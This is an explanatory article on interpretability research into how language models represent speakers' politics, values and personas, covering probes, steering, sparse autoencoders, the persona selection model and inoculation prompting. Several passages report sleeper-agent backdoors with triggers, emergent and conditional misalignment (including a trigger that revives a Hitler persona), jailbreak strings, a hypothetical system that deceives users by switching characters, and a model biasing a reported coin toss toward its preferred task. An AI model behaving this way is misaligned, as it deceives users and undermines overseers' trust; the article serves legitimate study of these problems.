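# How language models internally represent an author's politics, values and character

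## How researchers read and change a model's internal states

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. As it processes a passage, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which vary with who is speaking, such as whether the speaker is liberal or conservative, kind or cruel, a novel's villain or a helpful software assistant. Researchers find these numbers by recording the model's internal states and comparing them across texts. They then change the numbers while the model writes to test what they do. These methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field, but research on how models represent speakers uses only a few of the field's methods.

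### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the last step of each cycle like this:

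P(next token = v, given the text so far) ∝ exp(u_v · r)

Here r is the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of its last layer, and u_v is a fixed list for token v. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The larger the sum, the more likely the token. The earlier text, including any hint of who wrote it, can affect the prediction of the next token only through r.

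Developers first train a model only to predict the text in a vast collection of documents. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires some model of people. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. A persona is a speaker with consistent traits whom the model can imitate in this way. It may be a real person, a fictional character or an AI system.

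In post-training, the next stage, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model to make the Assistant's turns more helpful, accurate and harmless. The model still writes those turns one token at a time. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is one of the characters the model learned to simulate, and that post-training refines it.

### Where the numbers are

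Most current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, information computed early can persist to the last layer.

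An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, taken from the residual stream or from a single head. Researchers have to choose which activations to record. Kim and colleagues looked for political ideology in Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads each, so they had 1,024 heads to examine. A result from one layer at the last token of a prompt may not hold at another layer or in the middle of a sentence.

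### A direction in two dimensions

An activation with a thousand entries is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Researchers often assume that a property such as liberal versus conservative varies along a direction in that space. Barez and colleagues call this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that lie on curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

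The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average activations on another. In an invented example, a model's activations have only two entries. They average (5, 4) on speeches by conservatives and (1, 1) on speeches by liberals. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), a direction of length one.

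Projecting an activation onto that direction gives it a score. The conservative average scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and the liberal average scores 1.4. A new speech with activation (3, 6) scores 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0, close to the conservative average.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A strength of −5 moves the speech from (3, 6) to (−1, 3) and lowers its score to 1.0. Ablation removes the speech's entire component along the direction. It subtracts 6.0 × (0.8, 0.6) from (3, 6), which leaves (−1.8, 2.4) and a score of zero.

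| | Activation | Score along the direction | Score at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | (3, 6) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Steered, strength −5 | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ablated | (−1.8, 2.4) | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to the direction. The ablated speech's score of zero is not neutral, because the midpoint between the two groups is 3.9, and zero is lower than the average liberal speech's score. In a real experiment, the model continues computing from the altered activation, and the researcher compares what it writes with what it would have written without the change.

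### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to activations:

prediction = weights · activation

Researchers take texts with known labels, record the activations, and choose the weights, and usually a constant, that best predict the labels. Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, because it is easy to fit noise with long lists of correlated numbers. The fitted weights form a direction, so researchers can also use them for steering. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case in which Bürger and colleagues recorded Llama-3-8B's activations on true and false statements. After some processing, they used the activations from layer 12 to tell the true statements from the false ones with 94% accuracy.

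That figure comes from statements outside the training set, because a probe with enough weights can memorise the labels of its training examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples out or use cross-validation. For cross-validation, Kim and colleagues split the data in half, trained the probe on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The choice of held-out examples matters for politics, because a probe trained on a senator's other speeches may only have learned to recognise that senator.

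Studies in this area often report one of two scores. One is the area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC), which is used to compare two groups. It is the chance that a random member of the target group scores higher than a random member of the other group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If three conservative speeches score 6, 5 and 3 and three liberal ones score 4, 2 and 1, the conservative speech scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

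A direction with a very high AUC may be only one of many that separate the same two groups of inputs. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers built a direction from pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The direction picked out triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid's team attributed this to the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs being so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

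Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) applies when the property is a matter of degree. It compares two orderings, ignoring the distances between items, and ranges from 1 for identical order to −1 for exact reversal. If a probe orders four lawmakers from left to right correctly except that it swaps the last two, ρ is 0.8. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* that, across 13 models, those that shifted most when a user's profile carried a political label tended to shift least when the user stated an opinion (ρ = −0.76).

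### Steering a real model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used the subtraction method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion from the fiftieth token onward and subtracted the average across emotions. Then they removed the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text, because these had contaminated the scores.

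Researchers first used the directions as probes. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into a rating for each activity, as in chess. Activities that scored high on "blissful" tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71). The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction while it processed an activity. Adding "blissful" raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a probe correlated with the ratings, the more steering with its direction tended to raise them (r = 0.85), and this agreement is better evidence than either method would provide alone.

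### Finding features without labels

Probes and group averages only find what the researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ z₁ × direction₁ + z₂ × direction₂ + …

Nearly all the z values are zero for any one activation, because training penalises their total size as well as the error in the rebuilt activation. Each dictionary entry is a feature. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts on which its z value is highest and look for what they share, so a label such as "sarcasm" is a hypothesis about those texts. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others, who found features that are active where people in training documents flatter, keep secrets or speak sarcastically. Injecting these features made the Assistant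 do the same, which supports the labels.

An inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. A "conservative speaker" feature could stay at zero on a speech by an evangelical pastor for this reason.

### Presence, influence and ordinary use

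A successful linear probe shows that an activation contains information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that such a probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, so the information may still be present when the probe fails. A successful probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe for grammatical category that works by identifying individual words, most of which belong to a single category. A probe for political party could similarly rely on topics, home states or the names of opponents.

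Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score a predictor reaches from the text alone. Chen and colleagues' probes for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of Llama-2-Chat users reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that only counted short strings in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play written to reveal the attribute, so in Garg's view they cannot show whether the model internally represents the user.

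A probe can also detect information that a model makes little use of in a given task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe of the kind Bürger's team developed to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of an SAE by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

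Steering can show that pushing a model's internal state along a direction changes its output, but the push is often far stronger than anything the model produces by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors for simple tasks with other vectors of equal size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector reached 0.54, but three of the alternatives did as well or better. Without those comparisons, researchers would have credited the Qwen direction with an effect that other large pushes also produce. Even the Llama result does not show that steering recreates a state the model normally enters.

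Neither a probe nor a steering effect alone shows that a model ordinarily uses a direction. Ablation gives stronger evidence because it removes a component that the model itself produced. If the answers change, that component probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage other information. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged answers do not show the component was unused, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching also avoids oversized steering changes. It copies the component from the activation on one text into the activation on another, so the inserted value is one the model computed.

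### Topic, author, user and voiced character

These tools work on whatever contrast the researcher supplies, and in research on speakers that contrast is often ambiguous. For example, a conservative user might paste in a liberal columnist's article on gun control and ask for a reply in the voice of a libertarian judge. The topic, the article's author, the user and the character the model voices could each leave a separate trace in the activations. In many experiments, though, two or more of these coincide. When a base model continues the columnist's article, the author is also the character the model voices.

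Topic and author are the hardest pair to separate, because people with different politics write about different things. They can be partly separated. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could identify forum users' politics even from posts that were not explicitly political, although posts on subjects close to politics gave better predictions. This result covers only the models' answers, so it does not show which internal signal produced them.

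Researchers can easily confuse the author of a text with the user of a model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) derives a party direction from tweets by members of Congress, who are authors, and presents it as relevant to how a model treats its users. The inference from authors to users may be right, but it needs its own experiment.

Fu and colleagues show how to separate the user's influence on a model's answers from that of the persona the model is told to adopt. They kept 450 short news items fixed and varied the user's political label, the user's stated opinion and the model's assigned political persona. In three of the five models they tested with personas, the persona accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variation in political stance. It accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's label or opinion moved the answer.

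A model's representation of a speaker may also be short-lived. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at each position in the text, rather than persistently tracking any one person. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* also reports distinct representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. If political signals behave similarly, a probe that scores well on the columnist's sentences may be measuring something else once the judge begins to reply.

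## The author-inference hypothesis and its rivals

According to the author-inference hypothesis, a language model expresses different moral and political views after different texts because it estimates from each text who is speaking and then continues as that speaker would. This process has two links, and either can fail without the other. First, cues in the text, such as a byline or a turn of phrase, produce an internal representation of an author. Second, that representation shapes the outlook the model expresses, even on subjects the text never mentioned. For example, a model has only the first link if it recognises that a columnist is conservative but gives the same answer on gun control after any columnist's text.

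### Language models as models of authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes two claims about existing models. The first is that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The second is that these representations then help cause what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the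 articles the network generated were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the rest were consistent only with an O-type author.

A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles, which is evidence for the first link. To test the second, Andreas set the network's starting state to its average over A-type articles, and the network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. But an author in this world is only a set of propositions, so a network that had just learned which propositions appear together would pass both tests.

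Andreas also cites less tidy examples from models trained on real text. Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and others tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. About 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither altered prompt contained facts about the test questions. Andreas warns that such results reveal only narrow parts of an author's state, useful for particular tasks, and that the models have no general-purpose representation of beliefs or desires.

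Marks and colleagues list Andreas, the pseudonymous janus (2022), and Shanahan and others (2023) among those who discussed these ideas earlier. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay sceptical of the approach, credits janus with the picture of a base model as a "simulator" of many text-generating processes, which later training biases towards one kind of character.

### The arithmetic of guessing an author

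Author inference has a simple mathematical form:

P(next | text) = sum over authors of P(author | text) × P(next | author, text)

The first factor on the right corresponds to the first link, and the second to the second link. In an invented example, two columnists, Ada and Ben, are equally likely to have written an unsigned article. Ada would endorse a carbon tax with probability 0.7, and Ben with probability 0.2. Before anyone reads the article, the probability that its author would endorse the tax is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

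The article turns out to contain a phrase that Ada is four times as likely to use as Ben is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ada wrote it is now 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. This is true even if the phrase has nothing to do with carbon or taxes.

Further phrases are easiest to handle as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Ada divided by the probability of Ben:

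log-odds after reading = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio of phrase 1) + log(likelihood ratio of phrase 2) + …

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely Ada is than Ben to use the phrase. The sum of the log ratios is exact if each author chooses phrases independently. With natural logarithms, each phrase that Ada is four times more likely to use adds 1.39, whatever came before it.

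| Such phrases seen | Odds on Ada | Log-odds | Probability of Ada | Forecast for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

A transformer's layers also add their outputs to the residual stream, so a position along one direction of that stream would be a natural place to keep this running total. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) cites a related argument by Park and others that if a model has learned the right odds between a concept and its opposite, all the changes that make the concept more probable point in the direction that subtracting averages would find.

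That makes a linear direction plausible without proving that one exists. The log-odds in the table rise in equal steps, but the forecast flattens out below 0.7, so the model needs a non-linear step somewhere and could store a quantity other than log-odds. Each columnist beyond the first two would also require another running total, and the internet has many columnists. A model could also make the same forecasts without storing a total, by looking back at all the phrases each time.

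Bigelow and colleagues tested whether real models follow this arithmetic. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a character such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would agree with a new statement. They also steered the model towards the character with varying strength. In their theory, examples supply evidence and steering shifts the prior, so their effects should add in log-odds. With more examples, the model's answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off, and steering moved the point of abrupt change. The fitted equation predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98. It differs from the simple sum only in that each extra example counts for less than the one before.

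The fit is good evidence that something accumulates in this way, but it need not be information about an author. Because the examples and test questions came from the same collection, the same equation would also fit if the model were only tracking which kind of statement to agree with.

### Artificial worlds with and without consistent authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, asked how a model could learn a general notion of truth from internet text, which contains many errors and has no author who is right about everything. They proposed that models group together authors who tend to be truthful and share features such as a formal style, and that whether a model answers truthfully then depends on the group's common character, or persona.

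The researchers first recorded the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, as it read TruthfulQA questions. A linear probe used only these activations to predict whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases) of about 65%. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest subject categories, so it was not relying on topic alone.

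Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On 164 factually unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. They acknowledge that part of the gain might come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions from outside TruthfulQA, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning cut it to 31%.

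Their most controlled experiment used small transformers trained from scratch on equations. Each equation begins with a symbol for its author, and each operator has a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the experiment, the authors are consistent across operators. Some use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the main authors is right about some operators and wrong about others, so an author's truthfulness on one operator does little to predict their truthfulness on another.

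Joshi and colleagues then withheld one operator from the training equations of four new authors and asked the model to complete equations by those authors that used it. In the consistent world, the model gave true answers for the author who had been truthful elsewhere and false answers for the untruthful one. In the inconsistent world, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, whose closest match in the training data was wrong about that operator.

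This experiment cleanly demonstrates the second link, because the model extended a known author's outlook to a subject it had never seen that author write about. It also shows that the second link depends on training data from authors whose opinions on different subjects tend to go together. The experiment does not test the first link, since a symbol identifies the author to the model, and Joshi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

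Whichever kind of author the equation had, probes on the same networks recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, well above the scores for an unrelated control answer. The network seems to compute both answers and output one depending on the author. If large models do the same, fine-tuning could change a model's outlook with little training by changing which answer it outputs.

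A later experiment left authors out of the training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on pairs of statements, such as that France's capital is Paris and that Churchill's nationality is British. In each pair, either both statements were correct or both had random endings, and no symbol marked which. The networks first memorised the facts, then developed a direction that separates true first statements from false ones, because the truth of the first statement helps to predict the second. Real text has some of this structure. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

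In the simplest version, the network compares the ending it predicted with the ending it is given. When they match, the terms cancel and the activation is shorter. A normalisation layer, which rescales every activation to a standard length, turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their toy network has no linear separator without the normalisation, so a linear direction can depend on a detail of the architecture.

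The data contain only statements that occur together. One could still call the hidden true-or-false variable a reliable or unreliable author, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their work as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. But a linear direction for conservatism could likewise arise because conservative statements appear near one another, without any representation of a conservative person.

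### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend author inference from ordinary text to AI assistants. Their persona selection model consists of four claims:

1. Pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, with training examples as the evidence. If developers train the model to give a certain response, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given it gain weight.
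3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the context of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's character is a key determinant of how the system behaves, so a good way to predict the system is to ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues also qualify their claims. Understanding the Assistant may not explain everything the system does. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools. The Assistant's character need not be consistent across contexts. The language model may also portray the Assistant poorly, and it sometimes stops portraying it altogether, as when a request to repeat one word many times leads it to produce text that resembles pre-training documents.

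The best behavioural evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from Betley and others, who trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. The old bird names and the 38 states both fit an author writing in that period. Marks and colleagues explain the broad harm that can follow training on insecure code in the same way, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. That case is more ambiguous because careless programmers also write insecure code, and the theory would have fitted a model that became merely careless just as well.

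Three kinds of "complicating evidence" seem to count against the theory. Assistants make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They also contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then apologised. Finally, researchers have used automated search to find meaningless strings of characters that cause models to comply with harmful requests, although no plausible person would become more obliging after reading them.

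Marks and colleagues attribute all three to faulty simulation, much as a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. This explanation is reasonable in any single case, but it protects the theory from most of the evidence that could refute it, because it treats humanlike behaviour as confirmation and any other behaviour as a failed attempt at simulation. To be testable, the theory would have to specify in advance which failures come from a lack of ability.

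They are unsure how complete the theory is. On the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulation engine and only the characters it simulates have goals. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is at the other extreme, with the language model having alien goals of its own and wearing the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose among personas to serve some end, a second human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or the model might be following a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted.

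Marks and colleagues think that personas explain a good deal, for two reasons. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and the model can easily learn to play an assistant by reusing its existing simulation of people. Neither reason is certain to keep holding. Networks that start from random values can learn to play Go at a superhuman level through trial and error, with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. More post-training gives such behaviour more opportunity to develop without one. Marks and colleagues report that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that the theory still predicts just as well, but they offer no measurement.

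### Three rival explanations

A model's expressed outlook could change with the text, or stay the same, for reasons other than author inference. Each explanation leads to a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What determines the outlook | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Author inference | The speaker the model infers | A cue about the speaker that is unrelated to the topic changes the stance |
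| Association | The topic and wording | The stance follows the topic and wording even when the speaker changes |
| Fixed values | Post-training | The model represents different speakers but takes the same stance for all of them, while its base model's stance varies |
| Agency outside any persona | A goal of the network itself | Behaviour serves one goal across many personas, including those who would not share it |

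Association is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. A model may continue a passage about the Second Amendment with opposition to gun control because the two usually appear together, without representing anyone who holds that view. The explanations can be tested separately with a text in which a liberal author quotes a conservative passage to rebut it. Association predicts a conservative continuation, while author inference predicts a liberal one. The bird-name result is evidence against association by topic, but a looser association between old words and old facts could still explain it.

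The most direct evidence for fixed values comes from a coin-toss experiment. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will give it a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for a program to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. A person reporting a fair coin toss should say heads about half the time. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed close to even odds.

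So the Assistant's preferences affected the words of a different speaker, which simple author inference would not predict. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the model voices. They also allow that the network itself may have acquired the preferences, or that it has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The tasks were among those the model most and least preferred, so the effect may be much weaker for ordinary political opinions. In some models, those opinions do change with the speaker, as Fu and colleagues found when they assigned political personas.

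Agency outside any persona can be hard to detect. Marks and colleagues imagine a language model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would deceive its users even though neither character lies, so studying each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

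The strong form of this rival has little support so far. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual dialogue format and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. A network with its own coherent goals would presumably show some sign of them in that continuation.

### Inoculation prompting

If training examples are evidence about a character, then changing the context of an example should change what the model learns from it, even if the response stays the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed the context by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the fine-tuning examples, then removing it for the test. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always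 speak in Spanish" to each example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They applied the same method to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code greatly reduced harmful answers on other subjects, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A similarly worded placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect. Betley and others had earlier found that training on the same insecure code did not lead to harmful answers on other subjects in their tests if the users in the training examples openly requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

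The persona selection model explains the requested-code result with likelihood ratios. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to insert a security flaw that nobody wanted, so each such example raises the log-odds of malice. When the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant would write it too. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so even thousands of examples barely change the log-odds.

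One of Tan and colleagues' datasets is especially favourable to an account based on character. It contains only odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on it still produced some misalignment, which the instruction about malice also reduced. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had somehow picked up malign intent from the data.

However, their general explanation does not require a character. An instruction that asks for a trait makes the training answers less surprising, so fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This applies to speaking Spanish as much as to malice. To test whether the instruction works through what the model has already learned to predict, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then used each name as the inoculation. "You are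 Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an explicit instruction to use capitals, so a name can stand in for a trait, but not reliably.

The protection is also less complete than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on openly requested insecure code. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the classroom requests in the training data, its rate of misaligned answers averaged 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%.

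Author inference can accommodate a bad character that returns with the context in which the model learned it, but other triggers are harder to explain. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they asked the model its name in that format, it said Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating the model during training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also raised it substantially, though less, even though author inference suggests that this instruction should make an unexpected character less likely. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction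 left far fewer triggers.

These models seem to have linked a character to the form of an instruction, largely regardless of its meaning. In another experiment, the team linked a character to a topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. Association and author inference may both be involved, with the topic triggering the bad character and the character accounting for harm that extends well beyond recipes. Dubiński and colleagues call such cases "conditional personas".

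Training a model on its own responses weakens the triggers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original inoculation instruction brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own output and 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. When it had learned from its own output, instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which inoculates with an invented word at an earlier stage of training, reports that negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought out the behaviour.

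Wording alone does not explain which prompts act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce just before the model responds. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the inoculation context, the more strongly the prompt revived the suppressed behaviour. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text did, but it does not show whether the activations represent a speaker or a kind of prompt.

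## Experiments that name a politician or a news outlet

The most direct way to tell a model whose views to express is to name the speaker. A researcher asks the model for a statement by Elizabeth Warren or Rand Paul, records the activations just before the model writes it, and tests whether those activations vary with the politician's known views. Kim and colleagues did this for an entire US Congress, and several later studies have used their method.

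### Scoring lawmakers by their votes

Kim and colleagues trained their probes to predict DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from lawmakers' roll-call votes. The calculation gives each lawmaker a position and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the recorded votes as closely as possible. Two lawmakers who vote together on nine bills out of ten end up much closer to each other than two who agree on only one in ten. The calculation doesn't use party labels or speeches.

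The positions have two dimensions, but the researchers used only the first, which runs from −1 for the most liberal lawmakers to 1 for the most conservative. In a talk on the work, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this dimension alone accounts for 83% of the variation in how members of Congress vote. One number therefore summarizes an American lawmaker's votes well, though it may poorly summarize what a voter or columnist thinks.

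The researchers wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the start of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point. The model had not yet written anything political, so any trace of ideology had to come from the name.

### One probe for every attention head

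The three models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, all chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so the three are not fully independent tests. Each model has 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers fitted a separate ridge regression to each head.

In the middle layers, many of these probes reached a rank correlation of about 0.8 on held-out lawmakers. The best single heads reached 0.846 to 0.861, and averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885.

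| Rank correlation | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Scores shuffled among lawmakers | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Cube of the score | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| Sine of ten times the score | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| News outlets, with no new training | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

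The middle rows are checks. The non-linear probes are small neural networks trained on the same heads. They did slightly better than the linear probes on Vicuna, slightly worse on Mistral and equally well on Llama-2, so a weighted sum captures about as much as a more flexible function.

Shuffling the scores among lawmakers tests whether a probe could fit any labels. The shuffled scores give a correlation of about 0.15, which is probably above zero only because it is the best of 1,024 attempts. An effect that small cannot explain the correlation of 0.85 with the real scores.

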